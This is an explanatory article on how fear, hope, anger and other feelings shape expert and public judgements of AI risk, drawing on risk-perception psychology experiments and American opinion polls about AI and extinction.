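# Emotion in Expert and Public Reasoning About AI Risk

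## What is the dispute about emotion and AI risk?

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence, from lost jobs to human extinction. Specialists and the public disagree widely about how large that risk is. People who warn of catastrophe are accused of being carried away by fear or of frightening others for profit, and people who expect great benefits are accused of being blinded by excitement or money. The dispute about emotion is over whether fear, hope, anger and pride make judgements of AI risk worse, and whether anyone could judge the risk without them.

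An exchange in October 2025 illustrates most of the dispute. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), a speech to a conference in Berkeley, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic called himself an optimist about the technology but also "deeply afraid" of it. He compared today's AI systems to the shapes a child sees in a dark bedroom, but said that when the light goes on, these shapes turn out to be real creatures. He added that some people were spending huge sums to convince the public that the creatures were only a pile of clothes on a chair. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, answered that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture is when a company bends public rules to its own advantage.

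Fears about AI range from ordinary harms to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The International AI Safety Report, a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, covers misuse such as cyberattacks, malfunctions such as wrong advice, and effects on whole systems such as the labour market, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin. Hopes for AI are just as large. An essay from the investment firm a16z calls AI quite possibly the best thing civilisation has ever made, "far from a risk that we should fear". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a cooler position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, describing AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies.

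The debate over AI risk is emotional partly because the stakes are extreme. An Anthropic safety researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, as Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026). Direct evidence about future systems is also thin, and companies keep some of it to themselves. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. OpenAI then published richer data about its own models and, on a similar measure, found only a small speed-up. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, said he was "scared, sad,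 and angry" at the prospect of a runaway acceleration in 2027. Many of those who judge the evidence also have careers or money involved. One co-author of the METR report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it.

These conditions also encourage hype, meaning exaggerated claims about a technology's power to help or harm that attract attention, money or status. Researchers at the University of Oxford point out that hype about dangers can cause panic, or can make people hide "under the blankets" and ignore the problem. Hype about benefits leads people to neglect real dangers. So even if everyone agreed that emotion was distorting AI debates, it would not follow that people overrate the risk.

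### Affect, emotion and mood

Affect is the quick sense that something is good or bad, pleasant or unpleasant. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) observe in *The Arithmetic of Emotion* that it can occur without a person noticing. Psychologists don't all use the word the same way. In *Emotion and Decision Making*, a review of 35 years of research, Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014) use it as an umbrella term for emotions, moods and emotional traits.

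An emotion is more intense than bare affect and is usually about something, as when a person is afraid of a dog or angry at a colleague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), theorists have no agreed definition of emotion, though they agree on its usual components. A hiker who meets a grizzly bear judges it dangerous, feels something unpleasant, has a racing heart and a dropped jaw, wants to run, and attends to nothing else. Theorists disagree about which of these is essential. Some identify fear with the feeling, others with the judgement of danger, and others with the urge to escape. This matters for AI because if fear is or contains a judgement of danger, then fear of AI, unlike a headache, can be right or wrong.

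A mood is milder than an emotion, lasts longer and has no particular object, though some philosophers, such as Peter Goldie, say its object is the whole world. An analyst can be gloomy for a week without being gloomy about anything in particular, and still interpret a forecast more pessimistically than she otherwise would.

Her gloom is an incidental emotion in the broad sense, a feeling carried over from something unrelated to the matter she is judging. An integral emotion is one that the matter itself causes. When an investor is choosing between two funds, for example, Lerner and colleagues class fear of losing the money as integral and nerves about a speech later that day as incidental. They treat integral feelings as a defensible input to a decision and incidental feelings as irrelevant to it, though incidental feelings still affect people's judgments. They describe a 1983 experiment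 in which Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read newspaper stories chosen to lift or lower their spirits and then estimate how many deaths various causes produce. Readers of the grim stories gave more pessimistic estimates, even for causes of death unrelated to the stories.

An integral feeling can still be inaccurate. Someone afraid of flying may drive instead, though driving the same distance is far more likely to kill them. People also can't easily tell integral feelings from incidental ones. Västfjäll and colleagues explain that people tend to treat whatever they currently feel as a reaction to whatever they are considering. Someone who reads an article on AI and unemployment after a sleepless night may feel bad and be unable to tell how much of that feeling came from the article.

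### What an emotion can do to a judgement

An emotion can enter reasoning about risk in three ways. It can direct attention, it can shift the estimate of how probable a harm is, and it can reveal or set how much the harm would matter. (It can also move people to act, but that concerns what they do about AI more than what they conclude.)

Attention is the least controversial of these. Someone worried about AI will read the page of a technical report that everyone else skips. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued that reasoning needs such a filter, because sorting relevant facts from irrelevant ones could otherwise paralyse a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs his argument with one from Michael Brady, who holds that emotions also lead people to look for evidence about whether those emotions are warranted. A speaker who feels afraid before a wedding toast starts to ask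 whether there is any danger and whether a brilliant toast matters that much. Emotion also makes people miss things. People in love overlook faults, and sometimes massive evidence of deceit.

In Clark's story, the child turns on the light out of fear, which is a sensible way to find out what is on the chair. The fear does not make the shape more likely to be a creature. If the child stays in the dark and becomes more certain that something is there because the thought is so frightening, the fear has changed the child's estimate of probability. The best-known mechanism by which emotion does this is the affect heuristic, the habit of judging both the risks and benefits of something from one overall feeling about it.

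Value is harder to separate from feeling. How bad it would be if AI systems took over most paid work depends partly on lost wages, but also in large part on what work means to people, and it is hard to see how anyone could assess that without any feeling about it. Feelings also serve as what Västfjäll and colleagues call a common currency, letting people compare things as different as a lost occupation and a new medicine. Philosophers disagree about how feeling relates to value. On one view, grief or dread reveals a badness that was already there. David Hume was closer to the view that feeling determines what matters, writing that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions".

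### Probability, badness and counting the badness twice

Simple arithmetic shows why it matters which of these things an emotion is doing. A person's credence in a claim is the probability she assigns to it, from 0 to 100%. The expected loss from a possible harm is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be.

Suppose a water company wants an AI system to run its operations, and its engineers worry that the system might send out wrong bills or contaminate the water supply. The engineers rate how bad each failure would be on the same scale.

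| Possible harm | Credence | Badness | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bills | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Contaminated water | 1% | 5,000 | 50 |
| Contaminated water, after dread raises the credence | 5% | 5,000 | 250 |
| Contaminated water, with only repair costs counted | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

Contamination is a tenth as likely as wrong bills, but its expected loss is five times as large. If one engineer lies awake picturing poisoned families, she may raise her estimate of the probability of contamination from 1% to 5% by morning without having learned anything new about the plant. Her expected loss then rises from 50 to 250 because she has counted the severity of contamination twice, once in the loss of 5,000 and again in the probability of 5%. This is an error however terrible the outcome is, because how bad something would be is not in itself evidence that it will happen.

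A colleague of hers has entered only the cost of repairs, 1,000. Then he remembers how he felt when his own daughter was seriously ill, and he raises the figure to 5,000. His expected loss also rises fivefold, but it is hard to find a mistake, because his old figure left out the suffering and the new one includes it. Feeling can also distort a judgment of how bad an outcome is, as it would if he scored the same contamination at 5,000 in his own town and 50 in the next one.

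Extreme stakes make the problem worse. If an outcome has a badness of 1,000,000, raising one's credence in it from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 1,000 to the expected loss, even though no one would notice such a small change in their own credence.

Fear often accompanies a good reason to raise a probability estimate. If the engineer is afraid because she has seen a faulty sensor, the fault justifies a higher estimate. The severity of an outcome can also affect its probability, because people work harder to prevent terrible outcomes than mild ones. This is normally a reason to lower the estimate.

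*Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017) describes an experiment on whether the severity of an outcome affects how likely people think it is. Participants looked at a grid of cells representing apples, some of them bad, and estimated how likely a farmer's daughter was to pick a bad one at random. They gave higher estimates when the bad apples were fatally poisonous than when they were just sour.

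Professionals show a similar pattern, though less consistently. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, gave weather professionals in Southeast Asia the numerical chance of an impact and asked them to choose a warning from a grid of likelihood and severity. At the same stated chance, the professionals tended to choose warnings of higher likelihood for severe impacts. In the main study, this effect appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines, while a pilot had found it in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. When the researchers used the professionals' own severity ratings instead of the intended ones, severity and chosen likelihood were linked in every country. Experience with such warnings made no difference to the effect.

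This may not be due to fear. Liefgreen and colleagues explain it by the unequal harm of mistakes: underrating a deadly flood is much worse than overrating one, so a forecaster who wants the public to act has a motive to round up. That motive affects what forecasters communicate, and they may have believed the stated figure all along. The unequal harm is an excellent reason to evacuate a town at a 10% chance of flooding, but no reason to think the chance is higher than 10%. Emotion may still add to the effect. *Too Worried to Judge* (2018) reports a suggestion from earlier researchers that severity would inflate estimates more when people are emotionally involved.

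Some theorists doubt that people keep probability and value separate. Standard decision theories treat subjective probability as independent of an outcome's value and then multiply the two. *Stochastic representation decision theory* (2020) proposes instead that the probabilities people use depend on value from the start. If people choose this way, the engineer's mistake would be more common, but it would still not be good reasoning about the water supply.

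### Three things "bracketing emotion" can mean

People who ask for a discussion of AI that brackets emotion, or sets it aside, could want any of three different things.

They may want neutral language, such as "severe adverse outcomes" instead of "everyone dies". This is easy to do but achieves little by itself. Lerner and colleagues report that people who try to suppress an emotion typically show less of it but feel about as much as before, so calm prose is weak evidence that its author is calm. Clark instead urged people who work on AI to admit openly that they are anxious, excited and worried.

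Or they may want conclusions that do not depend on feeling, which is bracketing in the strict sense. One test is whether a person in a different mood, with the same evidence and the same view of what matters, would reach the same conclusion. In a 1998 experiment by Lerner and colleagues, anger left over from an unrelated event had less effect on participants' decisions about punishment if they expected to have to justify those decisions to an expert audience. These participants were as angry as the others but relied on better cues. Philosophers pursue something similar when they assess a debate argument by argument, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) do in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*.

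The third possibility is to leave out the stakes, on the grounds that talk of mass death or paradise is emotive. In the water company's table, this would mean deleting the badness column. A 10% chance of wrong bills would then rank above a 1% chance of contaminated water, which is absurd. An assessor can include the badness column and still write in a flat tone, and an impassioned speaker's argument can be sound without depending on passion.

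### Distortion or information

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, scholars for most of history studied emotions mainly as a threat to reason. The Stoics went furthest, holding that emotions are false judgements. In their view, a person who fears a tiger wrongly supposes that her life is important, when a sage would care only about virtue. Hardly anyone who complains of AI panic or AI hype would go that far. People who distrust emotion today make the more modest claim that it mainly distorts judgements of AI. They argue that moods, vivid images and self-interest produce feelings as readily as evidence does, and that people have so far had little chance to check feelings about extinction or utopia against results.

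The rival view is that emotion sometimes informs such judgements. Its supporters can point to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps combine feeling with thought. In gambling experiments, these patients kept choosing the riskier option, even to the point of bankruptcy, although they knew it was worse. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio concluded that they lacked the bodily signals that give other people a reasonable fear of high risks, but researchers still contest this explanation. The experiments may also be a limited guide to AI risk, because card players have quick losses to learn from and people facing a transformative technology may not. Someone assessing AI who could switch off her fear and enthusiasm would become more accurate and lose little if emotion mainly distorts judgement. But if emotion sometimes informs it, she might also lose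 her sense of how much the outcomes matter and miss evidence that worry would have led her to look for.

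## How do feelings change a judgement of risk?

Emotion may mostly distort judgements of AI, or it may sometimes inform them. Which is true depends partly on how it affects judgements of risk in general. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, though hardly any of their classic experiments involved AI. Participants rated nuclear power, pesticides or their own chances of a heart attack, or chose between gambles. Other psychologists have since repeated some of these experiments with much larger samples, and the findings only partly held up.

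### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s the public opposed some technologies that killed few people and tolerated others that killed many. To find out why, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to judge the risks and benefits of thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power (*How safe is safe enough?*, 1978). Participants also rated each one on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, and whether they can think about it calmly or feel dread. They rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of almost every scale.

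Later work sorted these qualities into two clusters: dread, which goes with a lack of control and large-scale deaths, and unfamiliarity, which goes with risks that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Dread turned out to matter more. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005) describe it as the main determinant of how the public perceives and accepts a wide range of hazards. They also report risk communication researcher Peter Sandman's view that experts and the public disagree mainly because experts look at figures such as death rates, while the public also responds to whether a risk is voluntary, controllable and fair. Sandman called these additional factors outrage.

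These surveys can't show that dread raises anyone's estimate of a risk. The same people supplied both ratings, and someone may dread nuclear power because she already believes it is dangerous. Caring about the qualities on the list isn't obviously a mistake, either. A risk that a company imposes on its neighbours may well be worse than an equal risk that a climber chooses, in which case outrage should count towards how bad the outcome is, not how likely it is. Unfamiliarity is also a fair reason for uncertainty, because a new technology has no long accident record. Researchers still use the design. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) revisited the 1978 ratings in *What makes risk acceptable?*, and *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* describes a further repeat with 24 activities, including some of more recent concern.

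### The affect heuristic

In the 1978 ratings, the riskier people thought something was, the less beneficial they tended to think it was, even though risk and benefit tend to go together in the world because people usually ban things that are dangerous and useless. People tend to rate cigarettes and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines and X-rays as the reverse. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that this inverse link depended on how good or bad people felt about the activity.

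In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge both the risk and the benefit of something from their overall feeling about it. The words "nuclear power", for example, may bring to mind a cooling tower or a mushroom cloud. Each image carries a good or bad feeling from past experience, and together they leave a quick overall impression. People consult that impression when asked how risky nuclear power is, and again when asked how beneficial it is, so a bad impression leads them to judge the risk as high and the benefit as low. This takes much less effort than weighing the evidence on each question separately, which is why psychologists call it a heuristic, or mental short cut.

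The inverse link between perceived risk and benefit might also arise without feeling, if people decide whether a technology is worth having overall and base both ratings on that judgement. To test this, Finucane and colleagues had 54 psychology students in Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars and chemical plants. About half saw an on-screen clock that ran out after 5.2 seconds, and the computer then beeped until they answered. If people rely on feeling when they have no time to think, the inverse link should be stronger in that group.

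The table gives the results as correlations. A correlation of −1 would mean that benefit ratings fall at a constant rate as risk ratings rise, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The first two rows leave out cigarettes and solar power, which had extreme ratings.

| Correlation between judged risk and judged benefit | With clock | Without clock |
|---|---|---|
| Across hazards, using the group's average ratings | −0.69 | −0.62 |
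| Across hazards, within one student's ratings (average) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across students, for a single hazard (average) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The results in every row are in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weak. The difference in the middle row only approached statistical significance, even on a lenient one-tailed test. Time pressure also made little difference to how long students thought. Those under time pressure spent about 4.4 seconds on each risk rating and the others about 5.5, so neither group deliberated much. Slovic and colleagues later wrote that the inverse link "increased greatly" under time pressure, but only the bottom row fits that description.

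The size of the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. Averaging cancels out individual variation, so the link looks much stronger in group averages than it is for any one person. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* reports a correlation of −0.85 on group averages, and −0.86 when participants rated risks and benefits separately. But when *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic* compared individuals' views of unlawful file sharing, the correlations were only −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books. The link is weakest when comparing individuals, as people do when they argue that AI enthusiasts see little danger because they like the technology.

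The second study by Finucane and colleagues was a better test of cause and effect. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text described only risks or only benefits, and made them look either high or low. The researchers tested whether students would also change their rating of whichever one the text left out. Some students, for example, read that nuclear plants had a good safety record and federal regulators on site. Their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their rating of its benefits, which the text had not mentioned, rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

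Averaged across students, ten of the twelve combinations of text and technology had the predicted effect. Among individual students, the texts shifted the rating they were aimed at only half of the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts.

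| What the text claimed | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change found (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The exception was the low-benefit text, which convinced people that a technology was less useful but did not lead them to rate it as more dangerous. The same text had already failed for two of the three technologies in 2000. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may react more emotionally to news of a danger than to news that a benefit is missing. Or people may know that useless technologies are rarely dangerous, since nobody would tolerate a technology that was both.

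So information about one side of a technology can shift people's view of the other side. A reader who learns that an AI system is good at spotting tumours may then think AI is less likely to cause accidents, even though the article never mentioned accidents. It is less certain that feeling causes this shift, because neither team showed that it did. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", which would make the questions about risk and benefit nearly the same. Their evidence on mood is also inconclusive. In their American sample, the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit was stronger among people who happened to be in a pleasant mood, while an earlier experiment had found it stronger among people whom researchers had put in a bad mood.

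### Fear and anger

Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, predicted that fear and anger would have opposite effects on judgements of risk. Under the affect heuristic, which distinguishes only between good and bad feelings, both should make the world look more dangerous, as the grim newspaper stories did for Johnson and Tversky's readers.

According to the appraisal-tendency framework, each emotion involves a particular way of seeing a situation, which carries over to the next thing the person thinks about. A frightened person sees the situation as uncertain and out of her control, while an angry person feels sure about what has happened and able to do something about it. Fear should therefore make people pessimistic about unrelated risks, and anger should make them optimistic. Anger should resemble happiness in this way, because happiness also involves certainty and control.

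In four experiments, Lerner and Keltner found that fearful people were more pessimistic about risk than angry people. In the largest, 601 students estimated their own chances of various life events compared with other people's. Fearful students tended to be pessimistic, while angry students were optimistic, much like happy ones. In another experiment, the researchers induced fear or anger in participants and found the same difference, which suggests that the emotions caused it.

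Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three experiments with 780 American adults. Their study was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before anyone collected data. Participants answered questionnaires about how fearful, angry and happy they generally were. They then rated how likely they were to experience each of 23 events, compared with people of their own age and sex. Overall, more fearful participants were more pessimistic, and angrier or happier participants were more optimistic, as Lerner and Keltner had found.

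The result differs when good and bad events are analysed separately. In this table, positive numbers mean more optimism and negative numbers mean more pessimism, with the other two emotions held constant.

| Type of event | Fear | Anger | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good events, such as winning an award | −0.19 | +0.68 | +0.41 |
| Bad events, such as developing cancer | −0.22 | −0.20 | +0.28 |

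Angry people were optimistic only about good events. They were about as pessimistic as fearful people about bad events, which are what a judgement of risk is normally about. Angry people also tend to be fearful and unhappy, and anger was linked to more optimism overall only after Lu and colleagues adjusted for this, in effect comparing people who were equally fearful and equally happy. Before the adjustment, angrier participants were slightly less optimistic overall, with a correlation of −0.15.

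Participants also chose between a safe and a risky programme for fighting a pandemic. Angrier people leaned towards the risky one, but fear made no detectable difference. Lu and colleagues note that this matches Bartholomeyczik and colleagues' 2022 analysis of many experiments, which found that incidental anger increased people's preference for risky options but found no evidence that incidental fear affected it.

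The team then extended the theory to hope, and the prediction failed. Hope is pleasant, but the framework groups it with fear as an emotion of uncertainty and low control, so hopeful people should have been pessimistic about ambiguous events. Instead, they were more optimistic. This may be partly because the questionnaire comes from a tradition that defines hope as a sense of agency and planning, which is close to the opposite of low control. Chambers (2024) titled his editorial recommendation of the study *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, which is a fair description. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment that induced the emotions, so their results can't show what fear or anger causes.

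### Anger at the thing and anger from elsewhere

*Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* observes that studies of specific emotions such as fear and anger usually use incidental emotion, which is caused by something unrelated to the risk being judged. Incidental emotion is easier to produce in a laboratory and raises fewer ethical problems than, for example, making patients afraid of their own cancer. But people who are afraid of AI or angry about it mostly have integral emotions, which are caused by AI itself, so most of this research concerns the wrong kind of emotion for a debate about AI. Researchers had often assumed that the two kinds work alike.

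In *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, Ferrer and Ellis (2021) pooled eight experiments with 5,336 participants. They kept the emotional experience the same but varied the risk that participants then judged. Some judged a risk that matched the source of their fear or anger (integral emotion), and others judged an unrelated one (incidental emotion). Incidental anger lowered people's estimates of risk, while integral anger raised them. When both kinds of emotion changed estimates in the same direction, integral emotion had the larger effect.

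An illustrator might be furious that a company trained an AI system on her drawings. If her anger worked like the incidental anger in these experiments, she would see AI as less dangerous, but the integral result suggests that she would see it as more dangerous. That judgement could be reasonable, because she has also learned how at least one AI company treats people whose interests conflict with its own. People usually learn something about a threat from whatever made them angry about it, so an experiment that matches the emotion to the risk may measure the effect of evidence along with the effect of anger.

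### Vivid outcomes and small probabilities

Feelings can also distort a decision without changing anyone's estimate of probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) compared prizes that stir strong feelings, such as a kiss from a favourite film star, with prizes that do not, such as cash. People preferred the less emotional prize when they were certain to get whichever they chose, but the emotional one when they had only a small chance of getting it. Standard theories of choice rule out this reversal, because someone who prefers the cash to the kiss should also prefer a 1% chance of the cash to a 1% chance of the kiss.

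Slovic and colleagues report that when the outcome of a gamble is emotionally powerful, the gamble's appeal changes relatively little even if the outcome's probability drops from 99% to 1%. This is because people react to how they picture the outcome, and they picture a kiss, for example, much the same at a 1% chance as at 100%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this effect probability neglect, and argued that it leads frightened citizens to demand protection from a terrible outcome with little regard for how unlikely it is.

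According to the theory in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, feelings jump when a vivid outcome becomes possible, change little over the broad middle range of probabilities, and jump again as the outcome becomes certain. Strong feeling should therefore make people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 30% chance may be hardly more upset than someone who thinks it has a 3% chance.

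People can make this mistake even when they know the odds. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over a bowl with 1 in 10. They said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. The engineer in the water company's table made a different mistake, because her dread changed her credence.

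Feelings can also change professionals' judgements of risk. In research that Slovic and colleagues summarise, experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused, compared with only 21% when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. They pictured violent men when they read "20 out of 100", but the percentage made them think of one person who would probably harm nobody. Specialists do better in some cases. Toxicologists took account of how much of a cancer-causing chemical people were exposed to, while members of the public were more likely to think that any amount was quite risky.

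### Large numbers of victims

Feelings respond poorly to the size of a harm as well as to its probability. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish valuing by calculation from valuing by feeling. When people calculate, each further unit adds about as much value as the last, but when they rely on feeling, they react to an image that barely changes with the number. People shown pictures of endangered pandas offered about as much money to save one as to save four. When dots stood for the pandas, people offered more for four.

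Slovic has applied the same idea to mass death, and calls it psychic numbing. The first death in a news story may move a reader to tears, but the ten-thousandth adds almost nothing to what he feels. This is a problem for the view that feelings reveal how bad an outcome would be. The water company's engineer who thought of his sick daughter could not have used that feeling to tell a hundred sick children from a thousand, and would have had to count them instead.

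### Why theory does not settle the direction of the error

Ignoring how small a probability is would inflate concern about human extinction, while ignoring how many people would die would deflate it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI-controlled chemical plant will have an accident that kills 8,000 people, and a 0.1% chance that AI will cause human extinction, killing about 8 billion. We can measure how bad each outcome is by the number of deaths, leaving aside the future generations who would never live. She correctly calculates 800 expected deaths from the accident, but her feelings may affect how she weighs extinction.

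| How she weighs extinction | Weight on probability | Weight on deaths | Result | Compared with the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By calculation | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million | 10,000 times as large |
| A 0.1% chance feels like 10% | 10% | 8 billion | 800 million | 1 million times as large |
| 8 billion deaths feel only 10 times as bad as 8,000 | 0.1% | 80,000 | 80 | A tenth as large |
| Both errors together | 10% | 80,000 | 8,000 | 10 times as large |

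Probability neglect alone makes her a hundred times too worried about extinction. Insensitivity to numbers alone makes her worry less about extinction than about the chemical plant accident. With both errors, she worries more about extinction than about the accident, but only a thousandth as much as her own credences call for.

Different figures would reverse that last result. If 8 billion deaths felt 100,000 times as bad as 8,000, the two errors together would leave her ten times too worried. Probability neglect could also make her less concerned than she should be, if she thought extinction had a 50% chance but it felt like 10%. The experiments on kisses and pandas can't provide the right figures for extinction, so theory alone can't establish whether emotion leads people to overrate or underrate the risk.

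The affect heuristic would also shift risk estimates in both directions, lowering them among people who like AI and raising them among people who dislike it. The effect of feelings may depend largely on how people imagine extinction. A film in which a machine hunts down one family makes the danger vivid without giving the audience any reason to think about its probability. Readers of a report that puts the possible death toll at 8 billion get a number too large to respond to emotionally.

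## How do the public and AI specialists feel about AI, and do their feelings track their estimates?

Pollsters have asked thousands of people how they feel about AI and what they expect it to do. Americans are more worried than excited, but their worries only loosely match their expectations.

### Worry and excitement in the polls

In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Some 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. In 2021 only 37% were more concerned and 18% were more excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Most of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular. Overall concern has hardly changed since,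 even though AI systems can now do far more, but among adults under 30 it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans, especially young adults, had cooled towards AI after two years of warming to it.

These results depend heavily on the words that pollsters offer. "Concerned" can describe a feeling or a calm judgement that something needs attention. Pew's question also groups terrified people with those who are slightly uneasy and see nothing to be excited about. In spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens to pick from a list all the words that described how they felt about advances in AI. Of these, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned", 23% "scared", 23% "hopeful" and 16% "excited". About three times as many people chose "concerned" as "excited", but as many chose "hopeful" as "scared".

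Pew also asked whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. If concern about AI came mostly from expecting job losses, the two should rise and fall together.

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 | 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
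| 65 and over | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Concern and the expectation of job losses rose together among young people. But among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell by nine points while the expectation of job losses rose slightly. People over 65 were the most concerned group in 2026 and the least likely to expect job losses. Many of them have retired and may be worried about other things, such as fraud or loneliness. Figures for single age groups are also less precise than figures for the whole sample. Still, if we know only that someone is worried about AI, we can infer little about which harms they expect.

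YouGov found a similar gap between political groups. Democrats were almost twice as likely as independents to call themselves scared (31% against 16%), but nearly the same share of each group (25% and 24%) expected AI's effects on society to be very negative.

### Expecting extinction and using AI anyway

In the same poll, 45% of people were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race (18% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned), about twice the share who said they were scared of advances in AI. The figure was almost the same in 2023, when YouGov asked 20,810 adults and 46% were concerned, but it has moved up and down in between. For example, YouGov (2025) reported a rise after March 2025.

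People can think a possibility is likely without treating it as a top concern. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of the whole sample, did not name AI.

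Many of the people who worry about AI must also use it. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly. In the spring poll, 26% said they never used AI tools and another 8% weren't sure. Even if all of these people were worried about extinction, at least 11% of the sample would still be both worried and users, and the true overlap is probably much larger.

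People who say AI is likely to cause human extinction may mean it even if they keep using chatbots and don't name AI as a voting priority. Staying off a plane that is likely to crash would save a person's life, but giving up a chatbot would do almost nothing to prevent extinction. Voters may also leave AI off their list of priorities because they think no politician can do anything about it. Still, the polls suggest that many people can call extinction likely without feeling much urgency, as one would expect if feelings respond poorly to very large numbers of deaths.

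Some of these beliefs may also be shallow. Android Central (2025) reported a YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Six months later, 54% told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. Opinion may have shifted, but some people probably say "somewhat likely" to any outcome a pollster describes.

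A related comparison supports the same conclusion. In early 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 45% were concerned about AI in the spring poll. Since AI is a technology, people should be at least as concerned about technology in general. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, but if people were adding up the risks from different technologies, we would expect clearly more concern about technology in general than about AI.

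Some people's preferences don't follow an estimate even when the pollster supplies it. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people who they would want to read medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Of those asked, 81% wanted both, 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only AI. Wanting both makes sense as a double check. The 14% chose the less accurate reader, perhaps because they distrust machines or want a doctor who can explain the result and answer for mistakes.

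### How people weigh AI's risks and benefits

Polls like these are too coarse to show how people get from particular risks and benefits to an overall opinion of AI. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) studied this with 1,100 people in Germany in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. Each participant saw a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do or be within ten years, from being humorous to destroying humanity. They rated how likely each statement was to come true, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative overall. Converted to a scale from −100 to +100, the average ratings were fairly risky (+35), about neutral in usefulness (−5) and somewhat negative overall (−20).

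The team then used regression to estimate how much risk and benefit each contributed to the overall rating, holding the other constant. Across the 71 statements, risk had a weight of −.504 and benefit a weight of +.710 (−.490 and +.672 in a fuller version of the model). People gave riskier statements worse overall ratings and more beneficial ones better ratings, and benefit counted about 1.4 times as much as risk. Together, risk and benefit accounted for 96% of the differences in overall rating between statements.

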